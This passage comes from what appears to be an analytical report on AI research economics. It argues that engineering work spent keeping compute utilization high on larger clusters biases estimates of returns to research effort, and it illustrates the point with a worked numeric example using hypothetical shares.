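A less visible bias can affect estimates of the returns to research effort. Engineers who keep utilization from falling on larger clusters are part of a developer's research staff, so their work is counted as research input. But studies that count operations attribute the result to compute, so the work adds nothing to measured research output. Because returns compare growth rates, a constant share of effort devoted to utilization cancels out, and the estimate is biased only if that share changes.

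Suppose that total research effort and operation efficiency both quadruple, so each doubles twice and the measured return is 1. The return to the effort that actually went into algorithms depends on how much went into utilization:

- If the utilization share stays at 20%, effort on algorithms also quadruples, and the return is 1.
- If the share rises from 20% to 40%, effort on algorithms only triples (from 0.8 to 2.4), and the return is 2 / 1.58 = 1.26.
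- If the share falls from 40% to 20%, effort on algorithms grows 5.3-fold (from 0.6 to 3.2), and the return is 2 / 2.42 = 0.83.

This argument is an inference from the accounting, and the shares in it are invented. Larger and more complicated clusters might have raised the true share, while shared software might have lowered it, since much of the work described in earlier sections came from NVIDIA and from open projects such as FlashAttention. When a developer adopts a kernel that someone else wrote, the developer's research input doesn't include the effort of writing it.

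Crediting researchers with every past recovery of lost utilization would still leave the estimate wrong, because the scenario assumes a fixed stock of chips. Without new hardware or larger clusters to lower utilization, there would be no further losses to recover. The engineers who now do that work could move to other tasks, and could also raise utilization on the existing machines. Higher utilization would count as efficiency in Tadepalli's model, which measures research output per unit of compute. But utilization cannot exceed 100%, which limits this gain, and they could make it only once.
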